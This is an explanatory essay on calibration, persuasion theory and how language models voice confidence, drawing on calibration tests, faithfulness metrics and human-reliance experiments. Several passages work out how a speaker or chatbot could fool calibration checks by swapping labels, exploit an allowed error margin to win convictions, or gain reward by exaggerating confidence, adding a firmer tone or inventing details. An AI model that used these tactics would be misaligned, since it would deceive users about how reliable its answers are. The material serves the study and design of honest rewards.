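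Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no idea how the outcomes arise can still produce calibrated forecasts by adjusting them based on how earlier ones turned out. In Jain and Perchet's model, knowledge lets a forecaster profit more from strategic forecasts.

Trusting calibrated forecasts still has some merit, because a listener who always acts on them could not have done better by taking any other fixed action on all the days when the expert issued a given forecast. The judge who hears "50%" does equally well by convicting or acquitting, but the expert could have told her the right verdict in every case.

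### A listener who learns from results

A listener might learn from experience how to act on each forecast instead of testing whether the forecasts are calibrated. After each forecast, this listener mostly takes the action that would have earned the most on past occasions with the same forecast, which is roughly how many standard learning algorithms work. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can do at least as well against such a listener as against a calibration test, and sometimes better.

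In their example, the outcome each day is either 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is either 20% or 80%. For the first half of the game, the expert honestly says "low" on the 20% days and "high" on the 80% days. Then it swaps the labels. The listener's record for "low" still includes the honest days, so the frequency of 1s after "low" rises slowly from 20% towards 50%, even though the true chance on those days is now 80%. The listener soon switches to an action suited to a chance between 25% and 50%, and stays with it until the end.

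The expert averages about 2.55 per day over the whole game, versus at most 2 under the calibration test. For most of the second half, the listener averages 3.8 per day when 6.4 was possible. A calibration test would have caught the swap if the labels had been the numbers 20% and 80%. Someone who has learned over months how far to trust a chatbot's "probably" has no such protection if an update changes when the chatbot uses the word.

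### What a small calibration error buys

No real speaker is perfectly calibrated, so any practical test has to allow some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a speaker would best use that allowance when the listener takes its predictions at face value. If no error is allowed, the problem is ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

The court example shows how quickly the allowance adds up. Suppose that the expert states 50% for a share m of the defendants, including all the guilty ones, and 0% for the rest. The true rate of guilt in the first group is 0.3/m, so the ECE is

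m × (0.5 − 0.3/m) = 0.5m − 0.3

If the test allows an ECE of ε, the expert can raise m to 0.6 + 2ε. Every 0.01 of permitted error is therefore worth two more convictions per hundred defendants:

| Permitted ECE | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.03 | 66 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 70 |

Models trained with RLCR still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.2 on unfamiliar questions. They weren't trying to persuade anyone, but a speaker trying to persuade could misstate its probabilities considerably without exceeding that error.

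When the speaker's payoff depends only on the number it states, Feng and Tang show that the best way to use the allowance is to make predictions that are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and accurate in the middle. They note that ordinary neural networks show similar patterns, and suggest their theory as an explanation. But those networks had no listener to influence, so an auditor can't conclude from this pattern that the speaker is manipulating anyone.

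Feng and Tang's speaker knows how often each situation arises. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the speaker instead learns from past examples. The paper also uses a weaker test. For each action a listener might take, the average prediction on the occasions when the listener takes it must equal the average outcome on those same occasions. For the judge, this means only two checks, one over the convictions and one over the acquittals.

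That is enough to ensure a listener who trusts the predictions couldn't do better by systematically replacing one action with another. With a single listener, the speaker still does about as well as a persuader who knows all the probabilities and chooses from the same set of predictors. The number of examples the speaker needs doesn't grow with the number of possible situations, which matters for a language model because hardly any two conversations are alike.

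Tang and colleagues intend benign uses, such as a power company issuing forecasts of grid strain to encourage people to save energy. Their method is designed to search for a persuasive predictor, but none of these theorems establishes whether a language model would find such a policy through ordinary training.

### Matching the model's own credence

The experts in these examples know their own credences and choose to state something else. A language model's report can also match the facts without matching its credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a set of answers, 70% of which are right, and its developer adds a correction so that it states 70%. The traveller is better off with the corrected number, but it isn't a sincere report.

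Sincerity is still worth measuring because a correction fitted to one set of questions may be wrong for another. Sincerity can also be assessed for a single answer, even if nobody knows whether it is true, whereas calibration describes only a set of answers.

Researchers usually measure a model's "intrinsic confidence" with the method from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). They ask the model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If the model tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:10, and 6 of the 20 new answers give a different time, its intrinsic confidence is 0.7.

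A second model then reads the original reply and estimates what probability a reader would give the claim, going only by the wording. This is the reply's decisiveness. The faithfulness of the reply is

1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

A flat statement that the train leaves at 23:10 has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.7. "I think it's 23:10, but check" might have a decisiveness of 0.65 and a faithfulness of 0.95.

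With a plain average of these scores, a model that never hedges would score its own average confidence, so a model that is usually confident could score high without hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give the bands equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

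That baseline is too easy to beat. A speaker who gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, though its hedges would carry no information. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its confidence. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better test of that.

### How faithful the models are

In the original tests, Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 by default because they never hedged. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, the best score was 0.70, but their decisiveness correlated only weakly with their confidence. The models hedged some answers they were sure of and stated others flatly when they were unsure.

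*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 by default, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence raised the scores by up to 61%.

They also found that methods meant to match confidence to accuracy can make hedging less faithful. On questions about obscure people and things, two such methods cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. An older method, temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's probabilities by one factor, did little harm and sometimes helped.

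Models may use hedges consistently but with different meanings than readers expect. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was 0.8, a reader could learn to read "perhaps" as 0.8. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

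For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 for questions from a different one. Predictions for all the other models were also worse on unfamiliar datasets, though only slightly for the two newest Gemini models. Different hedges also went with similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader could learn that hedging means less confidence, but not much about the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

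Models that reason at length before answering express doubt much more often, but they are not necessarily less confident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with copies trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, a Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from its internal activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

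These scores use a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It is also easier to score well on this version. If a model's confidence always lay between 0.6 and 0.9, reporting 0.75 every time would score about 0.93.

### Is agreement between samples a credence?

These measurements all depend on the estimate of the model's own confidence, and researchers disagree about what repeated sampling measures. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that a model is probably confident if it keeps giving the same answer and uncertain if its answer keeps changing.

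Yona and colleagues (2026) defend the measure on practical grounds. If a model's "I'm confident" means it would give the same answer again, and "I'm not sure" means it might well contradict itself, the reader learns something useful whether or not the answer is right. They also think this kind of honesty is achievable, because a model needs access only to its own state, not to the truth.

Evidence that agreement among a model's samples predicts correctness poorly doesn't show that agreement fails to measure the model's credence, because a credence can be badly wrong, as it was for the sincere expert who thought that everyone was probably guilty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89, but the correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.20. Even when at least 80% of its samples agreed,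 the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. These results are a good reason not to treat agreement as the probability of being right.

People's credences have causes, and people can hold them without introspecting. *Certainty robustness* (2026) therefore doesn't settle much by pointing out that agreement derives from a model's training data and architecture and isn't "an actual introspective certainty".

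A more serious objection is that a credence should fit with the speaker's other beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) takes facts that models state correctly in all of 30 samples and asks related questions around each one. It argues that a robust belief is connected to other knowledge, and that repetition of a single answer can't reveal those connections. On this view, a model doesn't believe that the last train leaves at 23:10 if it always gives that time but can't say anything consistent about the rest of the timetable.

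The amount of agreement also depends on "temperature", a setting unrelated to belief that developers choose to control how random a model's output is. If a model splits 70 to 30 between two one-word answers at a temperature of 1, it splits about 77 to 23 at 0.7, and at 0 it always gives the same answer. *MetaFaith* used a temperature of 1 and *Illusions of Confidence?* used 0.7. That difference alone would change the decision of the traveller, whose threshold is 0.75.

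Other ways of estimating confidence don't agree with sampling. Gani and colleagues applied three methods to the same pieces of reasoning. One uses token probabilities, another combines these with the model's internal activations, and the third restarts the reasoning from each step and counts how often the new continuations agree with the original. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the sampling estimate, so how sincere a model looks would depend on which estimate is used. They suggest that models may not have a single internal signal of uncertainty to report.

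If they are right, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model to report how repeatable its answers are, which may not be the same as how strongly it believes them. The method trains the model to match its hedges to the variation in its answers. A report score avoids this problem during training because it uses only the stated number and the outcome. But checking whether the trained model is sincere brings the problem back, because it requires an independent measure of the model's credence.

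## Rewarding the accuracy or usefulness of an ideal listener's belief

The prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment invented evidence because their reward rose with the juror's belief in guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. A developer could instead reward the prosecutor for the accuracy of the juror's final belief. With an ideal listener as the juror, the prosecutor would then do best by passing on everything it knows. An ideal listener knows how the speaker chooses its messages, starts from an accurate prior and updates by Bayes' rule.

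### Why more information never lowers the accuracy reward

Suppose a message leads the ideal listener to assign probability b to a claim. Of the claims sent with that message, a fraction b are true. The listener-accuracy reward therefore averages −b(1 − b), just as an honest report of a credence p receives an average Brier score of −p(1 − p). This function is convex and generates the Brier score. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that full disclosure is best for any speaker whose payoff is convex in the listener's belief.

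Suppose a vague message leaves the listener with a belief of 0.5. The speaker replaces it with two more specific messages, used equally often, that leave the listener at 0.2 and 0.8. The average reward rises from −0.25 to −0.16. The gain of 0.09 is the variance of the new beliefs around the old one. A variance can't be negative, so extra detail can't lower the average reward.

In the prosecutor's court, where 30% of defendants are guilty, the policies compare as follows:

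| Policy | Judge's belief in guilt | Conviction rate | Listener-accuracy reward | Share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Always 0.3 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.7 |
| Persuasive (imprecise test) | 0 for 40%, 0.5 for 60% | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.7 |
| Full disclosure | 0 for 70%, 1 for 30% | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

A prosecutor rewarded for convictions prefers the persuasive policy. With the listener-accuracy reward, the same prosecutor would disclose everything.

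The result still holds even though a language model often doesn't know the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the fact to be disclosed can be the best information available to the speaker. Suppose a well-calibrated chatbot answers many questions about whether a late train runs, and its credence is 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60, equally often. If it tells the travellers nothing, they all stay at the average of 0.78, and their beliefs have an average Brier loss of 0.170. If it passes on its credence, the loss falls to 0.149. The remaining loss comes from the chatbot's own uncertainty, which no wording can remove.

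Other proper scores give the same result, because the ideal listener's expected score under each is the height of that score's convex curve at b. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, use the logarithmic score, rewarding a model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text gives to the right answer. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This reward lets them score a whole paragraph of hedged claims without assigning a number to each hedge.

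The same reasoning applies to quantities, such as a departure time. If the listener loses the square of their error, their expected payoff is minus the variance that remains after the message, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course. For a yes-or-no claim, that variance is b(1 − b).

### Rewarding a good decision

With the listener-usefulness reward, the speaker and the listener have the same goal. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief b, and an ideal listener picks the action with the highest expected payoff. That highest payoff is a convex function of b, as the expected score is under a proper scoring rule, so full disclosure is optimal here too.

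But information that only moves the listener's belief along a straight stretch of the graph of expected payoff against belief doesn't raise her expected payoff. If the judge gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, her expected payoff at belief b is the larger of b and 1 − b, which makes a V with its point at 0.5. The persuasive policy moves her belief from 0.3 to either 0 or 0.5, both on the left arm of the V, so she gains nothing from it on average.

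Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker can match the payoff of any policy by just recommending an action that the listener then follows. The traveller should stay for dinner only if the probability of a late train is above 0.75, so the chatbot only needs to say "stay" or "leave". The table compares this advice with the chatbot's exact credence. It also includes a more cautious traveller, who loses 9 instead of 3 by missing a train and so should stay only if the probability is above 0.9.

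| What the chatbot conveys | Listener's belief | Payoff, first traveller | Payoff, cautious traveller | Listener-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.170 |
| "Stay" or "leave", for the first traveller | 0.875 or 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.153 |
| Its credence | 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.149 |

The first traveller does as well with the bare advice as with the exact credence. A reward equal to this traveller's payoff therefore gives the model no reason to distinguish 80% from 95%, or to state any degree of confidence. The accuracy reward favours the exact credence, but only by about 0.004. The cautious traveller needs to distinguish 80% from 95%, because the advice "stay" covers both trains worth waiting for and trains that are too risky.

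A developer who wants the model to express degrees of confidence could therefore train it with listeners whose stakes differ. If every threshold were equally likely, the average usefulness reward would reduce to the Brier score of b, because that score is a sum over decisions. Band and colleagues scored forecasts directly because it is difficult to trace how what readers learn affects their decisions and then pass the resulting payoffs back to the model.

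A recommendation may no longer be enough if the listener doesn't always take the best action. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, study listeners who may take any action that is nearly best. They find simple cases in which a speaker who only recommends actions gets at most half of what a richer set of messages could guarantee. This matters mainly when the speaker's goals differ from the listener's. If they share a payoff, the speaker loses only as much as the listener does when the listener chooses a slightly worse action, and that loss is small by assumption.

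### Nothing fixes what the words mean

These results concern what the listener learns from a message, not how the speaker words it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker commits to a policy that the listener can see, which determines what each message means. Economists call communication cheap talk if there is no such commitment and messages affect payoffs only through what the listener does. An equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is a way of speaking and a way of listening such that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

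Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a minimal example. The world is in one of two equally likely states, which only the speaker sees. The speaker and listener each earn 1 if the listener's action matches the state, and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the listener guesses and they earn 0.5 on average. If the speaker uses a different symbol for each state and the listener acts on it correctly, they earn 1. They also earn 1 if the speaker swaps the symbols and the listener reads them the other way round. In a third equilibrium, called babbling, the symbols have nothing to do with the state and the listener ignores them. They then earn only 0.5 on average, yet neither can improve on this alone, since the speaker gains nothing by sending informative symbols that the listener ignores.

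Stated confidence can take on arbitrary meanings in the same way. Here the chatbot has the same three credences as before, and the ideal traveller knows which words go with which credence:

| Words used at credences 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.60 | Ideal traveller's belief | Listener-accuracy reward | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "95%" / "80%" / "60%" | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.60 | −0.149 | −0.149 |
| "100%" / "95%" / "90%" | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.60 | −0.149 | −0.188 |
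| "60%" / "80%" / "95%" | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.60 | −0.149 | −0.231 |
| "90%" every time | 0.78 | −0.170 | −0.183 |

In the second row, "90%" means 60%. The listener-accuracy and listener-usefulness rewards are each the same for the literal, inflated and reversed numbers. Only the report score is higher for the literal numbers. But it is also slightly higher for a chatbot that always says "90%" than for one that uses the inflated code, although an ideal traveller can learn everything the chatbot knows from the inflated code. A newcomer who takes the inflated numbers at face value stays for dinner on hearing "90%", when the credence is 0.6, and loses 0.6 on average.

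*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) proves that this freedom exists in every cheap-talk game. If the speaker reshuffles the messages and the listener reinterprets them to match, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Any informative outcome can therefore be reached by using words dishonestly, even if both sides share an ordinary language. Sobel distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, from deception, which depends on the belief it produces. A chatbot that uses the inflated code lies to its ideal travellers without deceiving them. An expert who knows that a defendant is innocent, but says only that the case is uncertain, may deceive the judge without literally lying.

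Theory gives limited guidance on which equilibrium to expect. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria are ineffective in cheap-talk games. It proposes a new criterion, which selects the revealing equilibrium over babbling in an example where both sides gain from revelation. Wolitzky describes another approach that assumes a small chance that the speaker is simply honest and the listener simply credulous, or a small penalty for lying. If higher states also lead to higher messages and actions, these assumptions help select the most informative equilibrium in a standard case.

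Language models may start with some such advantage, because they learn from text in which "90%" normally expresses more confidence than "60%". But a small penalty for departing from a reference point doesn't necessarily keep words literal. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies a speaker who wants to influence the listener's action but is penalized for moving away from a private reference point, such as an internal estimate. Even a small penalty can bring communication close to full revelation, but it does so through increasingly inflated reports.

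Language models' wording drifts when the reward depends only on results. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine training that rewards correct final answers but doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning before them. They prove that this reward doesn't limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does. They also find that separate runs with the same starting model and data develop different ways of writing.

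That evidence concerns text a model writes for its own use, so the writer and the reader change together. A private code for confidence is most likely to develop under similar conditions, when training changes both the speaker and the listener. A fixed listener who reads ordinary English would help keep the meanings of words stable. But such a listener doesn't learn the speaker's policy as training changes it, so the full-disclosure result may not apply.

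### When interests differ slightly

In practice, a usefulness reward may also reflect an interest other than the listener's. Suppose a traveller's ideal time to leave the restaurant is equally likely to be any time between 22:00 and 23:00. The chatbot knows the ideal time. The traveller's loss is the square of the difference between that time and the time they leave. But because of the restaurant's referral deal, the chatbot's reward is highest if they leave 6 minutes after the ideal time.

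If the traveller believed exact times, the chatbot would add 6 minutes to each. A traveller who knew this would subtract 6 minutes, the chatbot would then add more, and exact times would lose their credibility. A coarser message can still be credible. The chatbot says either "before 22:18" or "after 22:18", and the traveller leaves at the middle of the stated period, 22:09 or 22:39. When the ideal time is exactly 22:18, the chatbot would like the traveller to leave at 22:24, which is 15 minutes from both. It prefers the first message when the ideal time is earlier than 22:18 and the second when it is later, so it has no reason to misstate the period.

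Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that whenever interests differ in a comparable way, the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in. In the example, a difference of 3 minutes allows at most three intervals, 6 minutes allows at most two, and 15 minutes or more allows only one, in which case the messages carry no information.

The chatbot is vague because it can't make exact times credible, even though more precision would raise its own expected payoff. In Wolitzky's formula, that payoff is minus the remaining variance, minus the square of the 6-minute difference. The squared difference is the same whatever the chatbot says, so if it could commit to a policy, it would choose full disclosure.

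Garrido-Merchán concludes that when two models have partly conflicting rewards, a richer channel won't make their communication more precise. This limit applies once both sides have adapted to each other. A traveller who kept trusting exact times would leave 6 minutes late every night.

### What the proof needs

The Brier loss splits into two parts for any listener's belief, ideal or not, as it does for a stated number. If r is the share of true claims among those that come with a given message, the listener-accuracy reward for that message averages

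−r(1 − r) − (b − r)²

The first term depends only on which claims the speaker's messages separate, so more detail can't lower its average, whoever is listening. The second term is a penalty for the listener's error. The full-disclosure result holds if that penalty is always zero, and it takes four premises to guarantee this. Three of them appear in the judge's calculation when she hears "guilty" from the imprecise test:

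b = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The 0.3 and 0.7 come from the shared prior, which has to match the real share of guilty defendants. The 1 and 3/7 are the rates at which the test flags guilty and innocent people, which the judge knows from the policy. Bayesian updating combines these numbers. Together, these three conditions ensure that the judge's belief b equals r, the true share of guilty people among those flagged.

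The prior matters only for messages that leave some doubt. A message that proves guilt raises the judge's belief in guilt to 1 from any prior above zero. But a persuasive policy can fail if the prior is slightly different. Yang and Zhang describe a seller who gets a buyer to accept nearly two thirds of a batch of apples, only a third of which are good. If the buyer's prior were 0.32 instead of 1/3, they would never buy under the same policy.

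An ideal listener who knows the speaker's policy must also know how reliable the speaker's information is. If claims that the chatbot gives a credence of 0.95 were true only 80% of the time, an ideal traveller would know this and end up with a credence of 0.80. The reward would then be the same as if the chatbot had given a well-calibrated 0.80, so the chatbot would have no incentive to correct the number.

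The fourth premise is that the developer measures the listener's belief, b, correctly. The other three make the listener's actual belief equal to r, but the reward depends on the number the developer records. Band and colleagues' training method, for example, can use a surrogate reader's forecast, so the proof applies to human readers only if the surrogate's forecast matches theirs. A usefulness reward doesn't require the developer to measure b, but the developer must record the payoff correctly, and the listener must take the best action given their belief.

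If b differs from r, the speaker can also raise its reward by choosing words that offset the listener's error, even when those words misstate its own credence.

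## How real listeners read confidence and when exaggeration pays

Unlike an ideal listener, people reading a chatbot's answer rarely know how it chooses its words, so they judge the answer by its tone, its length and whatever they can check themselves. In experiments, all three affect their beliefs, often with little relation to whether the answer is right.

### Tone and length

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right, based on the explanation that came with it. The questions were hard, and most participants had little else to judge by. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

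The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than chance.

A further experiment varied whether answers came with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and whether they had a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates rose with each step up in wording, so they did take in the hedges, but their estimates also rose with length. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra words didn't help people spot mistakes, since the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

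So a longer answer can raise the listener's belief b just as a higher stated number would, and an influence reward pays for either.

Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates were better calibrated and more reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. They selected these ratings after collecting them, so the analysis simulated a well-hedged model that no participant had used.

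### The same tone in different languages

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

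When a reply opened with strong wording, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence phrases were weak, but readers partly discounted the hedging, since they were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying how often listeners relied on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. The result was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for a small Llama model. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

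In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence an AI seemed to have in its answer. The average range for English phrases was 0.39 to 0.61, so a single reader's range spanned about 20 points on average. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the weakest hedges than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the strongest phrases. Each language had only seven to ten usable raters, and a model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases themselves.

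The two findings about Japanese can both be true because the studies measured different things. Strong phrases sounded less confident in one study and attracted more reliance in the other. A reader can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still decide to trust it.

### Errors that a hedge misses

When a model hedges some answers, that also affects how people read the rest. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle. A human helper sees the finished pattern and describes each piece to an AI worker, which picks a piece and places it. The helper normally can't see what the worker did and relies on its message. The researchers showed 210 people recorded games with GPT-4.1, in which only 36% of the moves were correct, and asked whether they would accept each move.

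| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

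For the third row, the researchers used the right answers, which no real system would have, to hedge about half of the wrong moves. For the fourth row, they added a hedge whenever the model's probabilities for the various pieces were widely spread. This hedged 42 moves, of which 69% were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, a hedge gave participants almost no information about whether a move was wrong. Participants still responded to the hedges, accepting hedged correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without the hedge.

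There is only weak evidence that people take the absence of a hedge as reassurance. With the model's own hedges, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves it failed to flag, compared with 56% when nothing was hedged, but the researchers didn't show that this difference was more than chance. With perfectly placed hedges, acceptance instead fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because seeing accurate warnings made people warier of the worker in general.

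The plain description made people more sceptical of wrong moves, even though the worker sounded as confident as before (86 out of 100 in both cases). In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations only made people more trusting. The results probably differ because helpers could compare the description with the piece they had asked for, while people reading about an unfamiliar subject had nothing to compare the explanation with.

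### Uncertainty at different levels of detail

A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the answer. A third saw a score for each step of the reasoning in a diagram. The last group saw a red highlight on each word, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

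The highlighted words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, with no sign that it rose more for right ones. The step-by-step scores didn't change agreement but reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. None of the displays made people more accurate.

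Each display estimated uncertainty differently, so the study can't separate the effect of detail from the quality of the estimates. Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest that the estimates were too confident to be much help. Still, a display meant to encourage caution made one group more likely to agree and another less likely to check.

### A listener who moves halfway

Consider a simplified listener who doesn't take the stated number at face value. This listener starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway to whatever number q the speaker states:

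b = 0.5 + (q − 0.5)/2

Suppose the model's credence is 0.7. If it states 0.7, the listener's credence becomes 0.6, and the expected Brier loss is (0.6 − 0.7)² + 0.21 = 0.22. If it states 0.9, the listener's credence becomes 0.7 and the expected loss is 0.21, the lowest possible. Rewarding the model for the listener's accuracy therefore favours the exaggerated number.

In general, the best number to state is twice as far from 50% as the AI's credence is, so it reaches 100% when the credence is 75%. Above that, no stated number is high enough to bring the listener's belief up to the AI's credence.

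| Credence | Belief after honest number | Loss | Best number | Belief after best number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.243 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.220 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.203 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.130 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.113 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.070 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.068 |

When the AI's credence is 0.9, even saying "100%" leaves the listener's belief at 0.75. The loss would fall by another 0.0225 if the belief rose to 0.9, so the AI can earn more reward by adding anything else that pushes the belief up, such as a firmer tone, a longer explanation or an invented detail. Once the belief passes 0.9, pushing it higher lowers this reward, whereas an influence reward would keep rising until the listener was certain.

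The pressure to exaggerate can be much stronger if the reward depends on a decision. Suppose the halfway listener is the traveller, who stays for dinner only if b is above 0.75. A claim of 100% raises b to exactly 0.75, so the traveller still leaves early. If the AI's credence is 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average, and leaving early is worth 0. Any extra phrase that persuaded the traveller to stay would therefore increase a listener-usefulness reward by 0.6 on average.

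### Other ways of misreading a number

How much exaggeration is rewarded depends on how the listener discounts stated probabilities. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects several formulas that psychologists and economists use to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule. The halfway listener follows one of them. Another, from the economist David Grether, raises the strength of the evidence to a power. With a prior of 0.5 and a power of one half, the listener takes the square root of the stated odds. To leave this listener at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the speaker has to state odds of 81 to 1, which is about 98.8%. Some stated probability will always bring this listener to the intended belief without a firmer tone, but it can be extreme.

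Other listeners overreact. If a listener moves one and a half times as far from 0.5 as the stated number does, an honest 70% leaves them at 0.8. Stating 63% leaves them at about 0.7, so the reward favours understatement.

Real people seem to do some of each. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right from its stated confidence alone, and fitted a curve to their judgements. At the start of the experiment, the average participant's curve was roughly

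log odds of belief = 0.60 + 0.69 × log odds of the stated number

The average reader takes a stated 50% to mean 65%, 70% to mean 77%, and 95% to mean 93%. A speaker would have to state 59% to make this reader believe 70%, and 97% to make them believe 95%. A model rewarded for this reader's accuracy would therefore learn to understate moderate confidence and slightly exaggerate high confidence. But individual participants varied widely, so a number tuned to the average reader would be wrong for many people.

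### One message for many readers

A published answer reaches many people at once. Suppose half of the audience are halfway listeners and half take numbers literally. If the model's credence is 70%, stating 74% gives the best average listener-accuracy reward. The halfway listeners then believe 62% and the literal ones 74%, whereas the honest 70% would have left them at 60% and 70%. The exaggeration reduces the average loss by only 0.001, and it leaves the literal readers worse off, since they would have matched the model's credence exactly if it had stated 70%.

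Disagreement among listeners has an effect of its own. Replace the literal readers with people who move one and a half times too far. The audience now moves the right distance on average, so one might expect the honest number to do best. In fact the best number is 66%. If α is how far a listener moves as a fraction of the distance to the stated number, the best distance to state from 0.5 is

(p − 0.5) × (average of α) / (average of α²)

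Squaring the errors gives more weight to listeners who overreact, because their errors grow fastest as the stated number moves away from 0.5. When α averages 1, any variation in it makes the average of α² greater than 1, so the best number to state is less confident than the AI's credence.

Exaggeration helps only if most listeners underreact to stated confidence and few overreact. A developer who trains a model on one type of listener and deploys it to everyone could push its stated probabilities in the wrong direction.

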